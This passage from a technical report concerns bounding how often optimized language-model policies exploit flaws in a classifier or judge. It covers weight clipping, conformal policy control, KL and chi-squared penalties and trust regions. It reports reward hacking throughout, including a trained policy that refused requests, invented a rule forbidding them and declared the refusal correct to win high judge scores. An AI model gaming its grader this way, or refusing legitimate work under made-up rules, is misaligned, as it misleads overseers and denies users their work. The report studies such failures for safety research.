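If clipping removes any probability, Z is less than 1, and dividing by Z makes the remaining outputs more probable. The true cap on the weights is therefore c/Z rather than c.

Let P be best-of-1,000 in the program-writing example. Its weight is 787 for the stored-answers program and 1.2 for correct, documented programs. With c = 16, clipping cuts the probability of stored answers from 39.35% to 0.8% and leaves the 60.65% for documented programs unchanged, so Z is 0.61. Dividing by Z raises the share of stored answers to 1.3% and the true cap to 26, so a developer who multiplied ε by 16 would report a bound that is too low. A true cap of 16 requires c = 9.8. The true cap never falls as c rises, so a simple search finds the right c. Z also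 varies between prompts, and a bound that covers all of them must use the smallest Z.

Another option is to draw one output from P and, if the clipping rule rejects it, return a fresh output from Q. This reassigns the removed probability to Q, so the weights never exceed c + (1 − Z), which is 16.4 in the example. But 39% of the outputs then come from Q with no selection, and the acceptable share falls from 98.7% to 91.5%.

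Computing Z exactly would require summing over every possible text, but rejection sampling can draw from the clipped policy without knowing Z. The sampler draws a candidate, keeps it with a certain probability, and otherwise draws again. Candidates can come from either P or Q. The table gives the acceptance rule and the expected number of draws per output for each, where w = P(y|x)/Q(y|x) is the candidate's weight.

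| Source of candidates | Probability of keeping one | Expected draws | Example, c = 16 | Example, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | min(w/c, 1) | c/Z | 26 | 2 |
| P | min(1, c/w) | 1/Z | 1.6 | 20 |

P is the more efficient source when c is above 1, and Q is when c is below 1. A value of c below 1 is valid. At c = 0.1, for example, Z is 0.05, so the true cap is 0.1/0.05 = 2.

The share of P's candidates that the sampler keeps is an estimate of Z, so the developer can estimate the true cap without labels. If the sampler keeps 614 of 1,000 candidates at c = 16, Z is at least 0.59 with 95% confidence, and the true cap is at most about 27.

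### Why the boldest policy that looks safe is a biased choice

One way to choose the cap is to reweight the calibration labels. Averaging w over the calibration set, with every output that is not a false acceptance counted as zero, gives an estimate of a candidate policy's false-acceptance rate that can be far lower than cε. Suppose 10 of 3,000 calibration outputs are false acceptances and the candidate policy makes each of them half as probable. The reweighted estimate is 0.17%. The bound cε with a cap of 16 is 9%, because it allows for every false acceptance having the maximum weight.

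Suppose we estimate the error of many candidate policies in this way and deploy the least constrained one that meets the target. Prinster and colleagues point out that this choice biases the estimate. Each estimate is partly due to chance, and a policy whose error is underestimated is more likely to pass.

For example, suppose the target error rate is 1% and each of 20 candidate policies has a true error rate of 2%. An estimate based on 300 direct labels would be at or below 1% about 15% of the time. If the 20 estimates were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one policy passes, and the developer would then deploy a policy with twice the target error rate. Estimates from a single calibration set are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Prinster and colleagues relate this to the "optimizer's curse", in which the option with the best estimate tends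 to be one whose estimate was too favorable, even when the estimates are correct on average.

Rare errors make the problem worse. In the program-writing example, if the calibration set contains no stored-answers program, the reweighted estimate is zero for every policy, including best-of-1,000, whose true rate is 39%. A single such program among 3,000 outputs would raise the estimate for best-of-1,000 to 26%. The average estimate over many calibration sets would equal the true rate, but the developer has only one set.

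The bound cε holds for every policy under the cap, so it doesn't have this problem, but it is loose when the policy avoids the errors that Q makes.

### Conformal policy control

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, also reweights the labels, but it makes the choice of cap part of the calibration. The developer supplies the optimized policy P, a target risk τ, and a reference policy Q whose true risk is already within the target. Each calibration output has a loss between 0 and some maximum B. For false acceptances the loss is 0 or 1, so B = 1. The steps are as follows:

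1. Compute P/Q for every calibration output and for a sample of outputs from P, and use these ratios to make a grid of possible caps.
2. Starting with the smallest cap, estimate Z and compute the weight of each calibration output under the clipped policy.
3. Estimate the largest weight that the next, unseen output could have.
4. Divide all these weights, including the one for the unseen output, by their sum.
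5. Multiply each calibration loss by its weight and add up the results. Then add B times the weight of the unseen output.
6. If the total is at most τ, go to the next cap and repeat from step 2. If it is higher, stop and use the last cap that passed.

The developer then deploys the clipped policy with that cap, using rejection sampling.

Step 5 gives the next output both the maximum loss and the maximum weight, so that a clean calibration set doesn't make every policy look safe. The weights of m calibration outputs average about 1, so for a clean set the total is about c/(m + c), where c now stands for the true cap. With 3,000 clean labels and a cap of 16, that is 0.53%. With the earlier 10 false acceptances at half weight, the total is 0.70%, compared with 0.17% for the plain reweighted estimate.

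The search stops at the first failure because risk doesn't always rise with the cap. In the program-writing example, the share of unacceptable outputs first falls and then rises as optimization gets stronger. Searching past a failure might turn up a higher cap that passes by luck. Standard conformal risk control, which the new method extends, assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the setting changes, so it can search from risky settings to safe ones and stop at the first that passes.

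The theorem states that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) × s.

The stability term s is the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one data point replaces another. The theorem also requires all the policies to give positive probability to the same outputs, which a developer can ensure by mixing a little of Q into P. The theorem doesn't need to assume that risk changes smoothly with the cap, because with clipping, a 1% change in c changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%.

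For strict targets, the stability term s can exceed the target τ. If τ is 0.1% and s is 1%, the guaranteed limit is 1.1%. The theorem doesn't give a value for s, so the developer has to estimate it. A single label can greatly change the cap. With 3,000 clean labels and a target of 1%, the search stops at a true cap of about 30. If one of those labels were replaced by a false acceptance with the maximum weight, the search would stop at about 15. Such replacements are rare, so the average change may still be small.

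Some extra condition of this kind seems necessary. Prinster and colleagues study a version in which the setting changes the loss instead of the policy, and they construct an example with three data points where the expected loss is 1.5 times the target, even with the worst-case allowance for the unseen point. For that version, they suggest aiming for a stricter target to compensate for instability, and note that a similar correction would work for policy control.

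The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and prompts, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a policy that exceeds the target. Prinster and colleagues contrast this with Seldonian algorithms, which return a solution only if they can show, with a stated confidence such as 95%, that it meets the user's constraints. This guarantee is more conservative and protects better against unlucky data. However, a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the solutions it produces itself, while conformal policy control can make an unsafe policy usable by clipping it.

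In practice, the method estimates several quantities that the theorem takes as exact:

- **The calibration weights.** When data come from several rounds of optimization, the exact weights require a sum over every possible ordering of the data, which is too large to compute. Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture instead.
- **The largest possible weight.** They use the largest weight found in a sample.
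- **Z.** They estimate it from samples too.

The second approximation is the most worrying for rare errors, because the sample may not include the output with the largest weight. When all the calibration outputs come from Q, a developer can avoid this risk by using c/Z with a cautious estimate of Z, since no weight can exceed c/Z.

### Experiments with policy control

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control in three settings. They also ran an experiment on medical question answering, but there they chose which claims to delete from existing answers and left the policy unchanged.

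One test involved active learning, in which a model chooses the data it will learn from next. The three datasets covered robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The optimized policy favored records about which the model was most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues defined some records as infeasible, mainly those that departed from the dominant pattern in the data, so that the policy would tend to choose them. Conformal policy control kept the share of infeasible choices at the target of 0.2 while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without any control.

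The sequence-optimization test is closer to language-model training. The task was to improve sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, scored by a synthetic function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences were infeasible. The reference policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. In each later round, the researchers sampled sequences from the current policy, scored them and trained the model to prefer the better ones. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With targets above 0.6, control stabilized the optimization, and some controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

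The remaining comparison used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of an unknown function to decide where to evaluate it next. The function had two inputs and an unknown feasible region, and the reference policy sampled mostly from a safe area away from the optimum. The researchers ran an existing constrained method at three sampling temperatures (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1), with and without conformal policy control. The violation rate was well above the target of 0.4 without control but stayed well below it at every temperature with control, and control left the reward similar or slightly better. Lowering the temperature seemed to reduce early violations slightly, but the developer would have had to keep adjusting it by trial and error, with no assurance that any temperature would meet the target.

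These results are good evidence that the method can control common failures without a large loss of performance, but much weaker evidence about a classifier with a 0.1% error bound. In all three settings, an oracle (a function that always gives the correct answer) determined the losses, so there were no labelling mistakes. In the sequence test, the oracle also provided the training feedback, so the policy had no classifier errors to exploit. The targets were also at least 200 times looser than 0.1%. With a 20% target, 100 clean labels allow a true cap of 25, but with a 0.1% target, 100 labels are too few to certify even Q itself.

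### How many labels a cap requires

Reweighted labels carry less information than the same number drawn directly from P. The effective sample size is the number of direct labels that would give roughly the same precision, about m/(1 + χ²). Since 1 + χ² equals the average weight under P, it cannot exceed the true cap c, so the effective sample size is at least about m/c.

For example, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 can produce only outputs in the top sixteenth, and only about 188 of the 3,000 calibration outputs fall there. If all 188 are clean, the rule of three gives a limit of 1.6%, the same as cε.

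For other policies, the effective sample size can be misleading. Best-of-16 has an average weight of 8.3, so 3,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 363. Applying the rule of three to 363 clean labels would give a limit of 0.8%, half the true worst case. The true worst case is higher because false acceptances may all be among the highest-scoring outputs, where the weights are close to 16 rather than the average of 8.3.

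To certify a rate of 0.1% at a cap of 16 with 95% confidence, a developer needs an upper limit on ε of 1 in 16,000. This takes 48,000 clean labels, or about 76,000 if one of them is a false acceptance. Even if the true rate under Q is 1 in 100,000, there is just a 62% chance that all 48,000 labels will be clean.

The conformal calculation needs about a third as many labels, because its guarantee holds on average instead of with 95% confidence. But its total can't fall below about c/(m + c), even with no errors. The table compares how many clean labels each approach needs, leaving out the stability term.

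| True cap | 0.1% target, 95% confidence | 0.1% target, conformal | 20% target, 95% confidence | 20% target, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 1,998 | 30 | 8 |
| 16 | 48,000 | 15,984 | 240 | 64 |
| 100 | 300,000 | 99,900 | 1,500 | 400 |

With 3,000 clean labels and a 0.1% target, the conformal calculation allows a true cap of 3. If we require 95% confidence, the same labels allow no movement away from Q. If the 3,000 clean labels were drawn from the finished policy P instead, they would be enough to certify 0.1% directly, however large P's importance weights are.

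More labels cannot help if Q makes too many errors. In the program-writing example, the true ε is 0.05%, so the bound cε cannot justify a cap above 2 for a 0.1% target, however large the calibration set is. A developer who wants a higher cap has to improve the classifier, accept a higher error rate, or show that the optimized policy avoids Q's errors.

### Choosing when to act instead of how far to move

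*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method with a similar name for a different kind of decision, choosing which people should receive a treatment. The method aims to limit the probability that someone receives the treatment and has a worse outcome than they would have had without it. A rule that only maximizes the average outcome can do badly by this standard. For example, it would treat everyone in a group where the treatment helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount.

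For each new person, Jin and Egami calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the treatment would harm that person, and recommend treatment only if the p-value is at or below the target harm rate. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so they use observable stand-ins for harm and select the calibration data for which these are most informative. For randomized experiments, the method guarantees that the harm rate stays below the target for any sample size, with no stability term and no assumption that the outcome model is correct. With observational data, they must estimate how people came to receive the treatment, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

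In its basic version, this method avoids the factor of c because the people in the experiment and those who come later are drawn from the same population. The policy only decides whether to act on each case, and doing nothing counts as harmless. Treating a random 1% of people would meet a 1% target but help few people, so Jin and Egami also study how to treat as many people as possible within the limit. The equivalent for a language model would be to keep sampling from Q and withhold doubtful outputs, much as Balaji's acceptance thresholds do. The original calibration then remains valid, but the model never learns to produce better answers than Q.

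## KL penalties to a reference policy during training

A developer who wants better answers than Q's has to train the model, and usually controls divergence from Q during training with a KL penalty. The penalty is simple to add, but it doesn't determine how far from Q the policy ends up.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

For each prompt, training tries to maximize

average reward under P − λ × KL(P‖Q).

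KL(P‖Q) is the average under P of ln(P/Q), and a reward r can also be written as λ ln(e^(r/λ)). Putting both terms under one average turns the objective into

−λ × average under P of ln(P / (Q · e^(r/λ))).

Let Z(x) be the sum of Q(y|x) · e^(r/λ) over all outputs, and define a new policy P* by

P*(y|x) = Q(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x).

The objective then equals λ ln Z(x) − λ × KL(P‖P*). The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero when P = P* and negative otherwise, so P* maximizes the objective.

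At this optimum, the importance weight of an output is e^(r/λ)/Z(x). Outputs with equal rewards have equal weights, and an output whose reward is higher by λ has a weight 2.7 times as large.

### Why λ is a price and not a limit

The optimal policy moves further from Q only while doing so raises the average reward by at least λ per additional nat. Its total divergence depends on the available rewards. The table shows the divergence at the optimum, in nats, for three prompts on which the classifier accepts different shares of Q's outputs. The reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for any other.

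| λ | 80% accepted under Q | 20% accepted under Q | 0.02% accepted under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 6.5 |

At λ = 1 the policy moves less on the last prompt than on any other, but at λ = 0.1 it moves by far the most there. A policy that always produced accepted outputs on that prompt would be ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats, from Q. The penalty for this divergence would be 2.6 at λ = 0.3, more than the possible reward of 1, but only 0.85 at λ = 0.1.

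The scale of the reward matters as much as λ, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Some training algorithms rescale rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt, usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the classifier accepts 2% of outputs on a prompt, the standard deviation is 0.14, and dividing by it makes the penalty about seven times weaker relative to the reward on that prompt.

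For rewards between 0 and 1, λ does imply two limits, though both are loose at the values developers tend to use:

- At the exact optimum, no weight exceeds e^(1/λ), because Z(x) is at least 1. A developer who can tolerate ten times the calibrated error would need a λ of at least 0.43. At λ = 0.1 the cap is 22,026.
- Any policy that does at least as well as Q on the penalized objective has a divergence of at most its gain in average reward divided by λ. A gain of 0.8 at λ = 0.1 allows 8 nats. If ε is 0.1%, the KL bound is already vacuous at 6.9.

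The second limit holds even if training doesn't reach the optimum, but in practice a developer should measure D directly and put the result into the two-coin bound. Alternatively, a controller can measure D during training, raising λ when D is above a target and lowering it when D is below. The controller works from noisy estimates and reacts only after the policy has moved, so the developer still has to measure D when training ends.

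### What an accept/reject reward does to the error rate

Suppose the reward depends only on whether the classifier accepts an output. All accepted outputs for a prompt then have the same reward and the same weight, so the penalty changes their total probability but not their proportions. If 1 in 200 of Q's accepted answers to a question is wrong, then 1 in 200 of the optimal policy's accepted answers is wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) presents this as a known result that holds for every λ above zero. As λ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches drawing from Q until the classifier accepts an output.

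For example, suppose that on every prompt the classifier accepts 20% of Q's outputs, and that 0.1% of all outputs are false acceptances. Then 0.5% of accepted outputs are errors. After full optimization the classifier accepts every output and the error among accepted outputs is still 0.5%, so the false-acceptance rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%. The largest weight is 5, so the bound cε is exactly 0.5%. The divergence is 1.61 nats, for which the KL bound is 32%.

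This guarantee is far better than one from a divergence limit alone, but it applies to each prompt separately. Suppose 1% of prompts are harder, and on these the classifier accepts only 0.02% of Q's outputs, half of which are wrong. Their false-acceptance rate under Q is 0.01%, a tenth of the rate on ordinary prompts, so they look safer than average. After full optimization, the classifier accepts every output on these prompts too, and half of them are wrong. The overall false-acceptance rate becomes 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.0%.

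| λ | Accepted, ordinary prompts | Accepted, hard prompts | Overall false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q itself | 20% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 0.6% | 0.44% |
| 0.1 | ~100% | 82% | 0.90% |
| near 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

A calibration set would almost certainly miss this problem. About 30 of 3,000 calibration outputs would come from hard prompts, and the chance that even one of them is a false acceptance is 0.3%. The problem is also hard to see in the average divergence, because the hard prompts raise it only from 1.61 to 1.68 nats at full optimization. A moderate penalty helps. At λ = 0.3, the policy gains most of the available reward on ordinary prompts and barely moves on the hard ones.

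Li and colleagues give a formula for the change in the overall share of accepted outputs that are wrong. From Q to full optimization, this share rises by −Cov(a, ρ)/(average of a), where a is Q's acceptance rate on a prompt, ρ is the share of accepted outputs on that prompt that are wrong, and Cov is the covariance across prompts. The overall share rises if accepted outputs are wrong more often on prompts where Q's outputs are rarely accepted. This seems likely in practice, since when a model can't solve a problem, most of its accepted outputs will be wrong answers that the classifier missed.

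The result also suggests a better way to collect labels. For each prompt, a developer can draw from Q until the classifier accepts an output, then label that output. The error rate in this sample estimates the error rate at full optimization, and it can be measured before any training. The drawback is that each hard prompt in the example would take about 5,000 draws.

All of this requires a reward that doesn't depend on how high the score is. In the earlier program-writing example, the classifier gives the stored-answers program 0.99 and correct, documented programs 0.90. If the reward is the score itself, the optimal policy produces stored answers 0.2% of the time at λ = 0.1, 8% at λ = 0.02 and 89% at λ = 0.01. If the reward is the accept/reject decision, it produces them 0.06% of the time at all three values.

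### Why trained models depart from the optimum

Training moves toward the optimum in many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and each step changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their model was a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with about 100,000 parameters. It answered each of 64 single-digit multiplication questions with one of 100 two-digit strings.

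On each question, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The verifier's false-positive rate stayed the same throughout, so all these verifiers would score the same in an ordinary audit. The researchers measured what they call the hack fraction, the error among accepted outputs averaged over questions. It started at 0.128 and would stay there if training only reweighted the accepted set.

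After training without a penalty, the hack fraction was 0.025 when each wrong answer passed on only one question and 0.160 when the same wrong answer passed on all of them. The fall to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 is within the margin of error because the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56. The table shows a much clearer rise with larger steps.

| Training method and step size | Change in hack fraction, wrong answer passes on one question | Change, same wrong answer passes on all | Final verifier reward, second case |
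|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 0.987 |

Adam is a widely used method for choosing the size of each parameter update. In the four Adam rows, the verifier's final reward is almost identical, but the change in hack fraction ranges from −0.051 to +0.869. A developer watching only the reward could not tell these runs apart.

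This happens because an update on one question also affects the answers to others. An update raises the probability of outputs that earn more than the average reward for their question, and lowers the rest. Suppose the model passes half the time on every question, and a certain kind of wrong answer passes on 80% of questions. Updates on those questions raise that answer's probability with a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and updates on the other 20% lower it with a strength of 0.5. The net effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. Once the model passes 90% of the time, the net effect is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. Training can therefore amplify a shared error early on and suppress it later.

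This calculation assumes that the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every question and that updates carry over equally between questions. Neither was true of the real models. Li and colleagues replaced the plain share of questions with one weighted by the model's own probabilities and by how strongly updates carry over. The weighted share correctly predicted the direction of the exact cross-question effect for 93% of averages over questions, but only 70% of individual questions. They also found that other effects of sharing were about as large as this one.

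In a control experiment, each question had its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same parameters. The hack fraction no longer depended on how many questions shared the wrong answer, which confirmed that sharing the transformer had caused the dependence. Even separate copies don't preserve the accepted set exactly, because ordinary policy-gradient training favors whichever accepted output is already more probable.

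Adding a KL penalty moved the results back toward the theoretical optimum, which was not always an improvement. When each wrong answer passed on only one question, a λ of 0.3 kept the hack fraction from falling at all and reduced true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps the model close to the mix of right and wrong answers in Q's accepted set. It helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

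The study also shows that a classifier's error rate is a poor guide to which errors need fixing. It compared two repairs to a verifier that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every question, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one question each. The first repair led to higher true accuracy, by 8 points at the smaller step size and 38 points at the larger one.

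These results come from a tiny model with two-digit outputs, and the researchers planted the wrong answers during earlier training instead of letting the model discover them. They have not tested the explanation on a language model. Still, the experiment shows that training with an accept/reject reward can change the error among accepted outputs.

### Evidence from language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard experiment. One reward model served as the "gold standard" for true quality. The researchers trained other reward models to imitate it, optimized a policy against the imitations, and scored the results with the original. The imitations' scores kept rising while the gold-standard scores began to fall, and a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard scores.

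In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores and used those models as judges in GRPO training. When the judges scored outputs without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

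Researchers tested whether a KL penalty would help by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against their largest judge, which has 14 billion parameters. They tried λ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. All five settings led to similar reward hacking, in which the judge gave high scores to outputs that the gold standard rated poorly.

This is good evidence against relying on penalties of the usual size, but weak evidence against strong ones. If the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the scores is one point, then at λ = 0.1 a one-point increase in score offsets the penalty on 10 nats of divergence, more than enough to make the KL bound vacuous at an ε of 0.1%. If the outputs in a group have more similar scores, the penalty is even weaker relative to the score. The experiment also covers only one judge and one starting model, and without the final divergences,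 it's impossible to tell how much error occurs at a given D.

Policies trained without a KL penalty against judges that reasoned before scoring earned very high scores from both those judges and the gold standard. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and then declare the refusal correct. Its outputs also beat a baseline model's about 90% of the time in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge. A developer who had used gpt-oss-120b to label a calibration set would have counted these refusals as acceptable.

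The clearest recent benefit of a KL penalty is more stable training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied asynchronous training, in which a model learns from outputs from older versions of itself. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, was unstable without a penalty but stable with a correctly placed one, even at a λ of 0.005. But the reward came from checking answers against the puzzle's rules, so there were no false acceptances for the penalty to prevent. When the training data were up to date, smaller penalties gave better results, and in a test on predicting the behavior of code, training without a penalty worked best.

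These studies suggest that a penalty limits the exploitation of a faulty classifier only if the penalty is large relative to the reward and Q's accepted outputs are mostly correct. In the multiplication study, λ = 0.3 was large relative to the 0-to-1 reward. A small penalty can still steady training on out-of-date data. The judge study did not clearly meet either condition, since its penalties were small and its graded reward favored some accepted outputs over others.

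Shah and colleagues note that developers can also avoid some of the performance loss by resetting the reference policy at regular intervals. But the penalty can then no longer support an error bound, because it measures distance from a recent policy whose outputs nobody has labelled.

### Chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty allows very large weights because it charges for the logarithm of the weight. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose charging for the weight itself, which amounts to penalizing the chi-squared divergence. Their practical version also keeps a KL term, and its optimal weights satisfy

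w + ln w = (r − a constant for the prompt) / λ.

The logarithm matters little for large weights, so w grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds 1 + 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, this cap is 11, compared with 22,026 for the KL penalty.

The KL and chi-squared penalties differ most on prompts where Q's outputs almost never pass. In the earlier example with 1% hard prompts, a KL penalty at λ = 0.1 raises acceptance on those prompts from 0.02% to 82%. A chi-squared penalty at the same λ raises it to only 0.18%, while acceptance on ordinary prompts still reaches 98%. The overall false-acceptance rate is 0.48% with the chi-squared penalty and 0.90% with the KL penalty. With an accept/reject reward, accepted outputs again keep their proportions on each prompt, because the weight depends only on the reward and the prompt.

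To guarantee a weight cap of 10, the KL penalty needs λ = 0.43 and the chi-squared penalty needs λ = 0.11. On a prompt where 20% of Q's outputs pass, acceptance then rises to 71% with the KL penalty and 95% with the chi-squared penalty. A chi-squared penalty can therefore offer more improvement for the same worst-case increase in error, at least at the exact optimum.

Huang and colleagues' own guarantee is for χPO, a method that learns from pairs of outputs drawn from Q, with the one people prefer marked in each pair, instead of using a fixed classifier. The theorem bounds how far the learned policy's average true reward can fall short of any other policy's. The bound depends on how well the data cover the other policy, measured by that policy's average weight, 1 + χ². It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labelled pairs.

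Chi-squared divergence appears here because the inequality used earlier to bound expected harm also bounds a learned reward's average error under P, given its average squared error under Q.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward has an upper limit, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one output depend only on the difference between the two rewards.
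- The model can represent the optimal policy under the penalty.
- The rewards that the model's probabilities imply stay within a known range, which developers can enforce by clipping.

The best λ also depends on the unknown true reward, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose λ from data. They offer a default value that works for all comparison policies at once but gives a weaker guarantee.

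The theorem limits the average loss of true reward but doesn't bound the false-acceptance rate, so rare and serious errors could remain even if the average is good. For a fixed classifier with a measured ε, the useful result is the cap of 1 + 1/λ, which holds only if training reaches the optimum. The cap is difficult to check for long outputs because a sample can easily miss the largest weights.

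### When training applies a different penalty from the one intended

Every formula so far assumes that training applies the stated penalty. In practice, nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from the outputs they sample. Let v be the ratio Q/P for a sampled token, given the tokens before it. Shah and colleagues study two common estimates:

- K1 = −ln v
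- K3 = v − 1 − ln v

Both estimators give the correct sequence-level KL(P‖Q) when summed over the tokens of an output and averaged over outputs sampled from P. K3 is popular because it varies less from sample to sample.

These estimates can cause problems when training uses them to change the model. Changing the parameters alters both the estimate for each output and how often each output occurs. The correct gradient of the average penalty, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that training needs, includes both effects. If a developer adds the estimate to the training loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the estimate, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the change in how often outputs occur. The table shows the consequences when the sampled outputs come from the current policy.

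| Estimate and where it goes | What training penalizes on average | Result in language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(P‖Q), as intended | stable |
| K1 in the loss | nothing | unstable at some values of λ |
| K3 in the reward | KL(P‖Q) minus a token-level KL(Q‖P) | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | token-level KL(Q‖P) | stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so the increases and decreases in ln P cancel out. K3 in the reward is worse, because the term with the minus sign pushes the policy away from outputs that Q produces.

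K3 in the loss is the most important case because GRPO made it popular. Training looks normal, but the loss penalizes the wrong direction of KL, which hardly restricts outputs that Q almost never produces. Suppose an output is a single token, and the only token the classifier accepts is a faulty one with a probability of 0.1% under Q. At λ = 0.3, the optimal probability of that token is 2.7% under the intended penalty, at a divergence of 0.06 nats, but 70% with K3 in the loss, at a divergence of 4.2 nats. If Liu and colleagues used GRPO's standard estimate in their judge experiment, this would be another reason their penalties made so little difference.

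Shah and colleagues confirmed the biases in a small model of binary sequences whose exact gradient they could calculate. They then trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. At λ = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss for both models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the improvements were 16% and 4%. These tests measured ability by checking answers against known solutions, so they don't show how much the choice between the two methods affects false acceptances. The single-token calculation suggests the effect could be large when the classifier has a rare blind spot.

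A developer can avoid the problem by putting K1 in the reward, or by putting either estimate in both the reward and the loss. These remedies work only if the sampled outputs come from the current policy. Asynchronous training samples outputs from older policies, so all four versions in the table are biased. An exact correction would multiply each estimate by a sequence-level weight, but that weight varies too much for long outputs.

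The bias affects the direction of training but not the measurement of D. A developer who trained with the wrong penalty can still get an unbiased estimate of KL(P‖Q) for the error bound by drawing fresh outputs from the finished policy and averaging K1 or K3 over them.

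## Trust regions and ratio clipping

A policy reaches its final distance from Q through thousands of updates. Most training programs also limit each update with a trust region or an approximation to one. These limits keep training stable but do not limit the total distance from Q.

### What a trust region guarantees

Each update uses outputs from the old policy to try to raise the average reward under the new one. Kakade and Langford (2002) showed how the two policies' average rewards are related, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts their result to language models. The advantage of a token is how much choosing it raises or lowers the expected final reward. The difference in average reward between the new policy and the old one equals the total advantage, measured under the old policy, of the tokens that the new policy chooses.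 Calculating that total directly would require outputs from the new policy, which are not available before the update.

A developer could instead reweight the old outputs. The exact weight of an output is the product of its token ratios, where a token's ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This product varies too much to be useful for long outputs, so training uses a surrogate that adds up the changes in the token ratios. The table compares the exact weight with the surrogate for an output of 100 tokens.

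| Ratio of every token | Exact change in the output's weight | Change according to the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | +0.105 | +0.1 |
| 1.01 | +1.70 | +1 |
| 1.1 | +13,780 | +10 |

The surrogate is accurate only when the new policy is close to the old one, and a trust region is the neighborhood in which it is accurate enough. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration stays close to the old policy by mixing in a small share of a new one. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximizes the surrogate under a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies.

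The guarantee uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For outputs of up to T tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, Qi and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ surrogate improvement − 2T(T − 1) × TV²,

where TV is the largest distance between the two policies' next-token distributions at any position. If the right-hand side is positive, the update must raise the average reward.

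If the measured reward is the classifier's decision, an update that replaces rejected outputs with false acceptances counts as an improvement. The false-acceptance rate could therefore rise with every update even though each one satisfied the guarantee.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the false-acceptance rate starts at 0.1% under Q and each update may move the policy by at most 0.001 nats from the previous one. If every update raises the rate as much as this limit allows, about 34 updates can bring it to 50%. The 34 divergences add up to only 0.034 nats, but the final policy is 2.8 nats from Q. A single move of 0.034 nats from Q could raise the rate to no more than 1.8%.

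For small moves in a constant direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. Dividing a long move into many short ones therefore makes the sum of their divergences very small, even though the total distance is the same.

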